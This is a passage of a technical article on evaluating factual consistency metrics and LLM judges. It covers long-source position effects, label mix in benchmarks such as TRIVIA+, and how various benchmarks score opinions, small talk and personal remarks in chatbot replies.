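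The effect was large for some of the smaller models. On one set of Wikipedia claims, Qwen2.5-7B was right 67% to 76% of the time with the evidence at the end, depending on the length of the input. With the evidence halfway through 16,000 tokens, it was right 52% of the time, compared with 62% when it had no evidence, so the harm from the long input outweighed the benefit of the evidence. Qwen3-32B was much steadier, and on average it scored higher with evidence at every position than with none. A real report would probably be harder than llama filler, since its other pages would resemble the evidence.

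Newer models seem less affected by where the relevant text appears. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the one useful document at five different positions among 20. In English, accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. With 500 questions per position, chance could explain much of a two-point difference. DeepSeek-V4 still varied by 6.2 points in Arabic. The models were tested on answering questions, which is easier than judging factual consistency, because a judge has to rule out support anywhere in the text.

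The evidence from actual summary checking is weaker. Wan and colleagues sorted each source's documents or sections so that the ones most similar to the summary came first, in the middle or last. Averaged over their five collections, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 63.3% with the relevant parts first, 61.7% in the middle and 63.1% last. Accuracy was lowest for the middle position, as expected, but the effect was small and inconsistent across collections. The largest change from reordering came from groups of news articles averaging only 767 words per group, so input length can't explain it.

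The position of the summary can matter more. In *LongNovel*, putting the summary before the source instead of after it lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.670 to 0.480 at 100,000 tokens, and GPT-5.2-chat's from 0.740 to 0.710. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.480 to 0.590. Because the better order depends on the model, developers should test both with the judge they plan to use.

Judges that compare two summaries can also change their verdict when the order of the summaries is swapped. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that this happened in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Scoring one summary at a time avoids the problem.

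### Plausible claims and irrelevant text

An LLM judge may also approve a claim because it matches what the model learned in training. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) gave LLM judges full court opinions along with claims about what those opinions held. Overall accuracy looked high, but even with the full text, the judges often approved claims that were good law in general and absent from the opinion. Their main weakness was failing to notice when the opinion didn't contain the claim.

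More text does not always help. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), access to the source accounted for all of the improvement in a judge's error detection, raising recall by 0.322. Giving the judge a plausible but wrong document of the same length raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. A search that returns the wrong passages could do similar damage, which is a reason to read the whole document, but the many irrelevant pages of a long source could do the same.

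The same paper found that a cheaper checker, a small entailment model given a map linking each claim to its evidence, caught slightly more errors than the LLM judge (recall 0.927 against 0.915) with a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, which paraphrase their sources, the small model's balanced accuracy was only 0.522. Plain LLM judges remain hard to beat in general, and Chen and colleagues found a basic one competitive with specialised detectors.

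### How two leaderboards check long sources

The FACTS Grounding leaderboard has judges read whole documents of up to 32,000 tokens. In the version that Cheng and colleagues described in December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each give a yes-or-no verdict on every answer, and the leaderboard averages the two. These judges replaced Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Cheng and colleagues compared old and new judges with human ratings of 320 answers, 68 of them ungrounded. The rates below follow from the precision and recall they report:

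| Judge | Prompt | Ungrounded answers caught | Grounded answers wrongly rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | old | 15% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | old | 29% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | old | 28% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | new | 49% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | new | 68% | 27% |

The new judges catch far more errors, but they also reject many grounded answers. If their false-alarm rates were the same on the leaderboard, a model that gave only grounded answers would score about 78%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2%, the best score in the December 2025 results, would then be only about 4 points below that.

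Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from documents, scores summaries with its own trained checker, HHEM, instead of an LLM judge. For its leaderboard, models summarise more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. HHEM gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The leaderboard was still active in May 2026, according to dev.co's *hallucination leaderboard* page, which gives the checker's version as HHEM-2.3.

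Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 13.6% in the results published shortly after its release, while the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Rates were generally higher for longer articles. Vectara attributes this to the models that write the summaries, but HHEM could also be giving more false alarms on longer articles. The announcement doesn't include human labels by article length, which would show how much each contributes.

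## Whether length itself causes the errors

Metrics generally make more mistakes on longer sources. In *Luna* (2024), for example, every detector got worse as the legal contracts behind the answers got longer. But long documents differ from short ones in other ways too. There are at least four explanations for the decline, and each makes a different prediction:

- **The number of tokens.** Models may handle any long input badly. If so, adding irrelevant pages to a short source should cause errors, whatever is on those pages.
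- **Scattered evidence.** In a long source, the evidence for one claim may lie in several places. If this is the problem, a claim that rests on one sentence should be as easy to check in a long source as in a short one.
- **More abstract wording.** Summaries of long documents often have to compress more. According to Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LongEval*, the scientific papers in one common dataset average 5,906 words and their summaries 163, a ratio of 36 to 1. For a dataset of legislative bills the ratio is 7 to 1. If wording is the problem, rewording a claim more abstractly should cause errors even when the source is short.
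- **Unreliable labels.** People find long sources hard to check too. If they mislabel more examples, a metric's measured accuracy will fall even though the metric is no worse, and correcting the labels should close the gap.

More than one of these explanations can be true, and they call for different remedies. For example, cutting irrelevant pages won't help if the problem is the labels.

### How much of the drop in TRIVIA+ is real

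Chen and colleagues released the TRIVIA+ benchmark in May 2026. It has 3,224 answers from three language models to questions about a supplied source. The median source is 2,800 characters long and the longest is 94,000. Up to six people labelled each sentence in an answer, and the whole answer counts as unsupported if any sentence is unsupported.

All six detectors had a lower F1 on sources of more than 5,000 characters (roughly 800 words) than on sources of less than 1,000:

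| Detector | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 | Drop, shortest to longest | Drop expected from the mix of labels alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM judge | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| LLM judge with three examples | 0.711 | 0.732 | 0.594 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| LLM judge with an optimised prompt | 0.701 | 0.725 | 0.535 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4-mini | 0.700 | 0.632 | 0.506 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
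| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

(SelfCheckGPT has a model answer the same question several times and checks whether the answers agree.)

The last column is a calculation from the published figures. The mix of labels affects F1 here, as it does in BEGIN: 40.0% of the answers about the shortest sources are unsupported, compared with 27.8% for the longest. If $p$ is that share, $r$ is the detector's recall and $f$ is its false-alarm rate, then

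$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{pr + (1-p)f + p}$$

Over the whole test set, the plain LLM judge's recall was 0.82 and its false-alarm rate about 0.29. At these rates, its F1 would be 0.73 when 40.0% of answers are unsupported and 0.64 when 27.8% are. The judge's whole drop in F1 could therefore occur even if its recall and false-alarm rate were the same at every length. For the other detectors, the changing share of unsupported answers accounts for between a third and four-fifths of the drop.

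The remainder is uncertain. The test set has 645 answers, and if it has the same mix as the full benchmark, only about 55 of them are unsupported answers about long sources. That gives each F1 in the "over 5,000" column a margin of error of roughly 0.1. Chen and colleagues also left the longest 16% of examples out of the data used to fine-tune Mistral-7B, so that detector was not trained on the longest sources.

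In TRIVIA+, the type of question probably changes with length, as the type of text does in TRUE and BEGIN. TRIVIA+ draws on five older datasets, the largest of which, DROP, supplies 1,339 of the examples. DROP's questions require reasoning about a paragraph, often arithmetic. Half of the answers to them are unsupported, compared with 14% for questions about COVID-19 papers. Chen and colleagues don't report length by dataset, but a single paragraph rarely reaches 5,000 characters. If no DROP source does, DROP makes up 60% of the examples below that length and none of those above it.

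Length was clearly responsible for the errors in one case. ReDeEP, a detector that examines a model's internal attention, ran out of memory on 14% to 22% of the test answers, depending on the model, and Chen and colleagues gave those answers a default score of 0.5.

### Inserted errors and natural errors

Long-document tests are much easier to build by inserting errors into correct text than by finding errors that models make naturally. Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of error. The wrong answers in HaluEval, an older benchmark, come from a model that researchers told to answer incorrectly, while those in TRIVIA+ and RAGTruth are natural mistakes.

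| Detector | HaluEval, F1 | RAGTruth, F1 | TRIVIA+, F1 | HaluEval, ROC AUC | RAGTruth, ROC AUC | TRIVIA+, ROC AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 | 0.999 | 0.871 | 0.777 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.675 | 0.906 | 0.586 | 0.795 |
| LLM judge | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.766 |

The fine-tuned detector is nearly perfect on inserted errors and much worse on natural ones. The LLM judge's ROC AUC is slightly higher on RAGTruth, which has natural errors, than on HaluEval, which has inserted ones. Its F1 is far higher on HaluEval, but F1 depends on the share of wrong answers, which again differs between the datasets. Half of HaluEval's answers are wrong, while the reported scores imply that only about 18% of the answers in RAGTruth's test set are.

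Inserted errors are easier for a detector to learn, though not always easier to check against a source. When Chen and colleagues plotted embeddings of the answers, HaluEval's wrong answers formed a separate group, while the natural errors were mixed in with correct answers. A detector trained on such data can recognise invented answers by how they are written, without checking the source. HaluEval's sources are also very short, with a median of 321 characters, which may also have helped detectors.

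A detector that ignores the source will be about as accurate with a 100,000-token source as with a 1,000-token one, so a long-document test built on inserted errors can hide a real effect of length. The test can also show a false effect if the share of inserted errors changes with length, as it does in *LongNovel*. A simple check is to run the detector on the claims without any source. If it still finds most of the errors, it doesn't need the source to detect them.

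The same problem affects training. Liu, He and colleagues extended an encoder to 32,000 tokens and report that fine-tuning works best on data that resembles real output in both style and error rate.

### Who wrote the summary

An early study of metrics on long documents suggested that length was only part of the problem. In *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?*, Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022) had three annotators rate 408 summaries of scientific papers and government reports. The source documents averaged more than 6,000 tokens. They then measured the Pearson correlation between each metric's scores and the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On government reports, BARTScore reached 0.51 when fine-tuned on the same type of document, but only 0.19 when fine-tuned on scientific papers. The test documents were the same both times, so the difference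 came from the type of document used for fine-tuning.

Zhong and Litman tested eleven checkers on four long-document datasets for *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*. These are the correlations for four of the checkers, with the datasets in order of source length:

| Dataset | Average source length (words) | AlignScore | GPT-4o | Gemini | MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
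| Ramprasad'24 (bills and medical papers) | 1,700 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| DiverSumm (scientific papers and government reports) | 3,200 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| UniSumEval (five types of text) | 3,700 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| LongEval (stories and medical papers) | 5,700 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

All four checkers did best on LongEval, the dataset with the longest sources. This doesn't show that length helps, because LongEval has only 80 machine-written summaries in this test, many of them full of errors, and bad summaries are easy to tell from good ones. Differences between datasets are clearly large enough to hide any effect of length in this range. They also change how the checkers rank, with MiniCheck first of the four on LongEval and last on DiverSumm.

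The age of the model that wrote the summary seems to matter more than length. DiverSumm's summaries come from BART and PEGASUS, which predate large language models. UniSumEval's come from nine models, from BART to GPT-4 Turbo, and its sources are only slightly longer on average. AlignScore caught 78% of the inconsistent sentences in DiverSumm but only 39% of those in UniSumEval, totalled across the error types that Zhong and Litman report. FineSurE, an LLM-based checker, caught 90% and 73%.

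Both checkers also raised many false alarms. UniSumEval has 392 inconsistent sentences out of 5,299, but AlignScore flagged 904 and FineSurE flagged 1,129. About 83% of AlignScore's flags and 75% of FineSurE's were wrong. FineSurE's share was higher on the older summaries, at 78%, so false alarms aren't limited to new models' writing.

The clearest comparison is within UniSumEval, where the sources come from the same five collections whichever model wrote the summary. GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings was 0.54 for summaries by the oldest models, 0.43 for those by open-weight LLMs and 0.02 for those by commercial LLMs. Gemini's correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.41 to 0.14 across the same groups. Source length can't explain these drops. Part of the cause may be statistical, because commercial LLMs make few errors, which leaves little variation for a checker to track. The remaining errors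 are also subtler. For example, most of the checkers missed that one summary called a character a space pirate when he actually hunts space pirates.

This supports the explanation based on wording, or at least on the kind of error. The stress test by Mujahid and colleagues also supports it, because paraphrasing a summary lowered its AlignScore even though the source stayed the same.

### How well people agree on long sources

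Koh and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other somewhat less than people who had judged summaries of short news articles. On average, 84% of them sided with the majority on a given sentence, compared with 91% in the news study. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.52 for Koh and colleagues, 0.58 in the news study and 0.46 in TRIVIA+. Chen and colleagues found that a single trained annotator was right only about 77% of the time. They suspect that the long sources caused the errors, but they don't report accuracy by length, which could help confirm it.

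Some of the disagreement between annotators that is usually blamed on long documents comes from asking them for a single overall score. Krishna and colleagues had people rate the same 120 summaries both by giving each summary one score and by marking each of its clauses as faithful or not. For summaries of science fiction stories, the standard deviation between annotators was 18.5 points out of 100 with whole-summary scores and 6.8 with clause-by-clause ratings.

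They also tested whether people can find errors in long stories. Annotators judged 50 clauses with inserted errors and 50 without, and 93% of their answers were right, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.71. When hand-picked relevant source sentences were highlighted, accuracy was 92%. Highlighting did save time at first, cutting the median time per clause from 116 seconds to 60 for the first five clauses. A long source therefore mainly slowed these readers down. However, the inserted errors were wrong names and negations, so the 93% probably overstates how well people find natural errors.

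Novels take too long for annotators to read just to check claims. *FABLES* (2024) avoided this problem by hiring 14 people who had already read the books. They judged 3,158 claims about 26 books averaging 121,000 tokens, at about $1.65 per claim. The books were new, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

Label errors can produce an apparent length effect by themselves. Suppose a checker is right 90% of the time at every length, and three annotators vote on each label. If each annotator is right 90% of the time on short sources, the majority is right 97% of the time, and the checker appears to be right 88% of the time. If each is right only 77% of the time on long sources, the majority is right 87% of the time, and the checker appears to be right 79% of the time. The measured accuracy falls by 9 points although the checker is just as good. (This assumes that the annotators'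 and the checker's mistakes are independent. If people and checkers tend to fail on the same examples, the apparent fall is smaller.)

### Adding only irrelevant text

The direct way to test length is to keep the claim and its evidence fixed and add unrelated text. Bernardelle and colleagues did this in their fact-checking test with llama filler. Averaged over all evidence positions, accuracy was usually lower with 8,000 or 16,000 tokens than with 2,000.

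But accuracy didn't decline steadily as inputs grew longer. On one set of Wikipedia claims, Qwen3-32B was right 82% of the time with the evidence alone. With 16,000 tokens of input, it scored 81% to 83% at nine of the eleven positions, its best results for any length. Its worst results at every position came at 4,000 tokens, where it scored between 70% and 80%. If the number of tokens were the main cause of the errors, accuracy should have been lower at 16,000 tokens than at 4,000.

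*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) makes the strongest case that length itself causes errors. On maths, question answering and coding, five models lost between 13.9% and 85% of their performance as the input grew, even when they could retrieve all the relevant information. Performance fell even when the added text was only blank space, and when the researchers masked the added text so that the models could not attend to it.

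Liu (2026) disputes the masking result in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*. He hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in up to 32,000 tokens of text and asked a small model for the code. When the model could see ordinary filler, accuracy stayed between 96% and 100%. Masking the same filler lowered accuracy by about 46 points. Masking leaves a large gap between the positions of the remaining words. Models aren't trained on such gaps, so masking may cause errors that ordinary length doesn't.

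What did hurt was similar text. When Liu filled the same space with other sentences about secret codes, including some that gave a different code for the river, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. The way models divide their attention helps to explain this. The share that goes to the evidence is

$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where $s^*$ is the attention score of the evidence and the $s_j$ are the scores of everything else. Suppose $e^{s^*}$ is 100 and each irrelevant word contributes 0.001. Thirty thousand such words add only 30, and the evidence keeps 77% of the attention. Three sentences that closely resemble the evidence might contribute 80 each, which would cut its share to 29%. In one of Liu's models, performance held up until the share fell to about 35% and then dropped steeply.

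A real report contains many near-duplicates of the relevant passage, such as tram figures for other years that look much like this year's. A longer report usually has more of them. If they cause the errors, length would still predict errors, but removing near-duplicates would help more than removing irrelevant pages.

Liu's task was to look up a number, and his retrieval models had at most 3 billion parameters. Checking a claim also takes reasoning, which length may harm more. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, one of his models scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of ordinary filler, and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space.

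Sinha, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)*, came closer to testing consistency metrics. They ran three detectors on the same answers twice, once with a whole scientific paper as the source and once with only the relevant section. With the shorter source, one detector's macro-F1 rose by 0.09 to 0.16, another's fell in three of four comparisons, and the third's barely changed. But they split the whole papers into chunks and based each verdict on the highest probability of an error in any chunk. This is like taking the minimum support score over the source, so the comparison mixes the effect of length with that of a bad aggregation rule.

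### A test for consistency metrics

No published study seems to have run a clean padding test on factual consistency metrics, although it would not be hard to do. Researchers could take 200 supported and 200 unsupported claims from real model-written summaries and collect every source sentence that bears on each one. For "Trams overtook buses this year", that means four passenger figures, which fit in half a page. They would then check every claim in five versions:

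| Version | What the metric receives | What a drop would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short | The claim and its evidence | (baseline) |
| Padded | The short version plus 50 pages on an unrelated subject | The number of tokens matters |
| Crowded | The short version plus 50 pages from the same report that don't affect the claim | Similar text matters, if the drop is larger than with padding |
| Scattered | The crowded version with the four figures on distant pages | Scattered evidence matters, if the drop is larger than with crowding |
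| Reworded | The short version with a more abstract claim of the same meaning | Wording matters |

Annotators would label the claims from the short version, where mistakes are least likely. The labels would carry over to the other versions if someone confirms that the added pages neither support nor contradict the claim, and that the rewording keeps its meaning. A second group could label the version with added pages from scratch. Any extra mistakes would show how much length reduces the labels' accuracy.

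Using the same claims throughout keeps the share of unsupported claims at 50%, which avoids the problem with F1 in TRIVIA+. It also makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose padding turns 30 of the 400 verdicts from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 5 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. With two separate sets of 400 claims and an accuracy around 80%, the margin would be 5.5 points, so the same fall could be due to chance.

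## How opinions and small talk should be scored

An entailment model judges whether the source implies the whole target text, and no source implies "I'm going to try that for now". The model is therefore working as trained when it rejects a correct reply that ends with a friendly remark like this. A better entailment model won't fix this, because people first have to decide whether such replies should count as consistent. The main benchmarks disagree about that, and some follow different rules in different places.

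### How one remark sinks a supported reply

The quoted ending comes from the therapy example in *TRUE*, where a reply correctly repeats that therapy and gradual exercise can help some patients, then adds the remark in the same sentence. Call the repeated fact $A$ and the added remark $B$. A source implies "$A$ and $B$" only if it implies both, so a sound model's probabilities obey

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le \min\big(P(A),\,P(B)\big)$$

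If the model scores the fact at 0.95 and the remark at 0.02, the whole reply can score at most 0.02. This low score is correct for entailment, because the source neither implies nor contradicts the whole reply.

An invented fact would get the same low score. If the reply ended with "and most doctors now recommend it", the source would neither imply nor contradict that either. The low score shows that part of the reply lacks support, but not whether that part is a factual claim that needs it.

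Splitting by sentence, as SummaC does, doesn't help here because there is only one sentence on each side. Adding a full stop before the remark would create two sentences scoring 0.95 and 0.02, but their average of 0.485 would still fail at a threshold of 0.5. With four supported sentences before the remark, the average would be 0.76 and the reply would pass. The verdict would therefore depend on punctuation and length, and a false sentence in place of the remark would also pass.

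Splitting the reply into single claims would separate the remark from the fact, but someone would still have to decide how to score the remark. That decision can affect many replies. In *Rome was built in 1776* (Santhanam, Hedayatnia et al., 2021), crowdworkers rated 3,600 replies that GPT-2 models wrote in conversations based on Wikipedia. Of the 2,781 replies that suited the conversation, 912 (33%) contained nothing to verify. These included opinions, suggestions, questions and personal information. The models were old and imitated human chat, so the share is probably lower for a modern assistant that answers questions about a document.

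### Ignoring remarks

*TRUE* doesn't count opinions and chit-chat as factual information. The best argument for this is that developers use the check to find out whether a reply misinforms the user about the source, and a remark like "That sounds like fun" can't do that. Honovich and colleagues took the same view in their work on Q², calling the consistency of such remarks with outside knowledge "mostly irrelevant". Ignoring these remarks also keeps a friendly chatbot from scoring lower than a terse one that states the same facts.

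A reply with no factual information passes a consistency check automatically. "Hello there!", for example, contains no facts that could disagree with the source. A chatbot that only greeted users would therefore get a perfect score, unless a second check, like the one in FACTS Grounding, tested whether it had addressed the request.

A metric also needs a score for a reply with nothing left to check. When Q² has no usable questions about a reply, it falls back on an entailment model and gives 0.5 if the source neither implies nor contradicts the reply. But Honovich and colleagues classified replies scoring 0.5 or below as inconsistent, so Q² can discard every question about a personal remark, as intended, and still reject the reply.

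The other difficulty is deciding what counts as a remark. "I think trams carried 90 million passengers" begins like an opinion, but it makes a claim that the transport report could refute. If "I think" were enough to exempt a sentence, a model could avoid nearly all checking by hedging.

### Counting remarks as unsupported

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a stricter test in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A sentence $s$ passes if a reader would be willing to affirm "According to $P$, $s$", where $P$ is the source. "According to the passage, I'm going to try that for now" clearly fails. A whole reply fails if any part of it is unsupported.

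Their guidelines apply this directly to opinions. In one example, a user asks who expanded the Palace of Versailles. The reply correctly names Louis XIV but adds that he was "a very good person", and the guidelines mark it as not fully attributable because the document doesn't support that opinion. Annotators also rejected a human-written reply about Kentucky in which the speaker mentioned having parents from there. BEGIN's instructions also list "personal stories/opinions" as unsupported, alongside false and unverifiable information.

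The test doesn't reject opinions as such, though. If the document had praised Louis XIV's character, the reply could have passed.

This rule suits a system meant only to convey what a document contains. A doctor reading a summary of a patient's notes doesn't need the summariser's feelings about them, and an unsupported judgement such as "the treatment went well" could do harm. The rule is also simple, because annotators only have to decide whether the source supports the text, not whether the text is an opinion.

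Scoring replies by whether a source supports them can rank a chatbot above the people whose conversations it learned from. Rashkin and colleagues tested replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations in which people chat with the help of Wikipedia passages. They used only replies that followed a question, to avoid pure chit-chat. Among the replies that annotators could understand, the source fully supported 92.4% of those from a model trained to stay close to it, but only 15.6% of those written by people. The people were free to add their own thoughts, and many did.

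Rashkin and colleagues don't recommend using the score that way. They note that strict attribution can conflict with the aims of a chit-chat system, and they leave open how to evaluate systems that both inform and entertain. They also question whether a system should exist if users can't tell which of its statements need a source.

### Giving remarks their own label

A separate label avoids treating a greeting as either a success or a failure. *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* introduced BEGIN's "generic" label for replies such as "Sorry, I'm not sure about this topic". Such a reply is better than an invented answer, so a metric shouldn't score the two alike. But it doesn't show that a chatbot can report its source correctly, so the metric shouldn't count it as correct reporting.

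BEGIN's label for generic replies covers only those that share no new information, so personal stories and opinions still count as unsupported. The boundary between generic and personal replies is hard to place. "I don't know about that" is one example of a generic reply, but an annotator could reasonably call "I've never heard of stamps" personal information, even though it is also about what the speaker doesn't know.

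*DialFact* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2021) classifies a reply as verifiable if it contains at least one piece of factual information that Wikipedia could confirm or refute. All other replies, including opinions and personal information, are non-verifiable. If a reply mixes personal remarks with facts, DialFact judges only the facts. For example, when a user asks whether the speaker has been to Ireland, "I haven't been but want to!" is non-verifiable. "I haven't been. Isn't it somewhere in north Pacific?" is verifiable because it suggests a location for Ireland, which the source refutes.

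DialFact also labels every non-verifiable reply "not enough information", the same label it gives factual claims that the evidence can't settle. Anyone who keeps only this final label can't tell the two apart.

FACTS Grounding and TRIVIA+ have a label for sentences that need no support, but neither keeps it in the final verdict. In FACTS Grounding, Jacovi and colleagues count an answer as accurate if each claim is grounded in the prompt or doesn't require grounding, so exempt sentences don't affect the score. The benchmark rarely tests this exemption because its requests exclude creative writing and analysis of an author's tone or intent. The newer version described by Cheng and colleagues kept the same requests.

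In TRIVIA+, the label for such sentences is "Supplementary", and the guidelines give the example of a note that the answer reflects the writer's understanding of the article. Chen and colleagues count supplementary sentences as faithful, but they told annotators to use the label only if no other applies. Another label, "Not Mentioned", covers any information that the article neither confirms nor refutes. A chatbot's own opinion fits that description, so an annotator who followed the guidelines literally would mark it as unfaithful. The prompt for the paper's LLM judge is more lenient and allows supplementary text that makes no specific factual claims. The judge and the annotator could therefore disagree about an opinion even if both followed their instructions.

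These are the labels that each scheme gives to a whole reply:

| Scheme | Only small talk | Only an opinion or personal remark | Supported fact plus a personal remark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *TRUE*, by its definition | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| Rashkin and colleagues | not designed for it | not attributable | not attributable |
| BEGIN, 2022 version | generic | unsupported | unsupported |
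| DialFact | non-verifiable | non-verifiable | supported |
| Santhanam and colleagues | not applicable | not applicable | consistent |
| FACTS Grounding | accurate, if it addresses the request | accurate, if it addresses the request | accurate |
| TRIVIA+ | faithful | unclear | unclear |

An entailment model has three labels, but none of them can serve as the extra label. To test such models on BEGIN, *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* treated "implied" as supported, "contradicted" as unsupported and "neither" as generic. But most invented facts are neither implied nor contradicted. A model that correctly output "neither" for an invented film award would be marked wrong, because BEGIN's label is "unsupported". This mapping probably explains part of entailment models' low scores on BEGIN.

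People also find the extra distinction hard to make. When Gupta and colleagues asked DialFact annotators whether a reply was verifiable, chance-corrected agreement was only 0.49. Some people read "Guns N' Roses was the greatest rock band of all time" as an opinion, for example, and others as a factual claim. Agreement was higher, from 0.69 to 0.79, when Rashkin and colleagues asked annotators only whether a source supports a text. Those annotators were trained full-time staff, while DialFact used crowdworkers, so the question itself may explain only part of the gap.

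Before showing annotators the source, Santhanam and colleagues had them rate how much a reply needed verifying. This was a sensible precaution, because someone who already knows that the source doesn't support a sentence may be tempted to excuse it as an opinion.

### One benchmark, several rules

Not all the labels that *TRUE* took from older datasets follow its exemption for opinions and chit-chat. It counts BEGIN's generic replies as inconsistent and leaves out DialFact's personal ones. It uses the Q² dataset's labels unchanged. That dataset's annotators first skipped consistent replies that were only chit-chat, such as "Hi, how are you?" They later labelled the other system's reply in each conversation, which added 488 replies. These weren't selected in the same way, so they may include some chit-chat.

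A greeting is therefore exempt by definition, wrong in BEGIN, and mostly absent from the other two dialogue datasets.

These choices can decide which metric looks best. Imagine a test set with 400 supported factual replies, 400 unsupported ones and 200 greetings. Two metrics each judge 90% of the factual replies correctly, both the supported and the unsupported ones. One rejects 95% of the greetings, as an entailment model might, and the other accepts 95% of them. Their balanced accuracies would be:

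| How the benchmark labels greetings | Metric that rejects greetings | Metric that accepts greetings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inconsistent | 90.8% | 75.8% |
| Consistent | 75.8% | 90.8% |
| Left out | 90.0% | 90.0% |

The two metrics check facts equally well, yet either can lead by 15 points depending on how the greetings are scored. Leaving the greetings out compares their fact-checking fairly, but it doesn't show how each metric would treat greetings in use.

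DialFact gives a sense of the possible effect on real data. Its validation set has 1,745 personal replies and 8,691 factual ones, of which 3,342 are supported. The factual replies match the number in TRUE almost exactly. If TRUE had kept the personal replies and followed its own definition, they would have made up 34% of the consistent examples. The entailment model ANLI had a ROC AUC of 0.777 on the factual replies. Assuming that it scored personal replies about as low as inconsistent ones, its ROC AUC on the full set would be

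$$0.66 \times 0.777 + 0.34 \times 0.5 \approx 0.68$$

If TRUE had instead labelled the personal replies inconsistent, the figure would have stayed near 0.78. The assumption is rough, but BEGIN's results support it, because the metrics there scored generic replies as low as unsupported ones, or lower.

Even a small number of such replies can matter. In the 2022 version of BEGIN, only 6.4% of the replies are generic and 23.5% are supported. If the generic replies were counted as consistent, they would make up about a fifth of the consistent class. A metric that rejected them all could then pass at most 79% of the consistent replies, however well it checked facts.

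### Experiences a model cannot have

In one example from Santhanam and colleagues, a user asks a chatbot whether winters are cold where it lives, and it replies that they are, because it lives in the Arctic. The paper classifies this reply as personal information with nothing to verify. That would be reasonable if a person had said it, but a chatbot's claim to live in the Arctic is false, and we can tell without a source. The claim in TRUE's therapy example is also false when a language model makes it, because a model can't take up exercise.

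A metric that ignores personal statements accepts both replies. Counting those statements as unsupported would reject both, but it would also reject "I hope this helps". Neither rule detects the actual problem, which is that the system has described itself incorrectly.

A system's claim to personal experience is more harmful when users could treat it as evidence. Claiming to live in the Arctic is mostly harmless, but "I've seen this treatment work for dozens of my patients" is invented evidence that a user may act on. A rule that exempts every sentence about the speaker would exempt this one too. A safer rule would exempt tastes, greetings and good wishes, but not experiences that a reader could take as evidence. Strictly, factual consistency means agreement with the source, not truth in the world, so a developer could also leave false claims about the system itself to a separate check.

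### Opinions that assume a fact

An opinion can also contain a factual claim. Santhanam and colleagues give the example reply "Rafael Nadal is my favorite of the Big Four", paired with a source that lists the four tennis players. The preference needs no support, but the reply also implies that Nadal is one of the four. The source confirms this, and they label the reply as consistent.

If the reply named Pete Sampras instead of Nadal, the preference would still be beyond dispute, but the reply would wrongly assume that Sampras is one of the Big Four. Linguists call such an assumption a presupposition, and a common test is whether the sentence still implies it when negated. For example, "Pete Sampras isn't my favorite of the Big Four" still implies that he is one of them.

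A checker that exempts every sentence expressing a preference will miss the error, while one that fails every opinion will catch it but also fail the correct Nadal reply. To score both replies correctly, a checker has to separate the preference from what it assumes and check only the assumption. Questions need the same treatment. DialFact's reply about the north Pacific is grammatically a question, but it could easily mislead a user about which ocean is involved.

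### Opinions that a summary reports

If a summary states that a politician opposes a tax, it is making a factual claim about what the politician thinks, not giving an opinion of its own. The source can support or refute that claim, so none of the rules for remarks should exempt it.

A sample summary in the guidelines by Rashkin and colleagues states that the chairman of the English rugby club Saracens wants the salary cap scrapped. The article reports that he had spent much of the week arguing for this. Rashkin and colleagues mark the summary as not fully attributable, but they list only a stadium name and a nickname for the club as faults, not the statement of the chairman's view.

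The same article quotes the club's director of rugby, who has no intention of overspending on players. If the summary had attributed the chairman's view to him, that would have been a factual error, just as a wrong date would be. A filter that skipped sentences containing "wants" or "believes" would miss the error.

A summary can also drop the attribution. For example, "The salary cap should be scrapped" presents the chairman's view as a recommendation without saying whose it is. A rule that ignores opinions would pass this sentence, although it misrepresents the article. The "according to" test would reject it, because the article reports the view without endorsing it.

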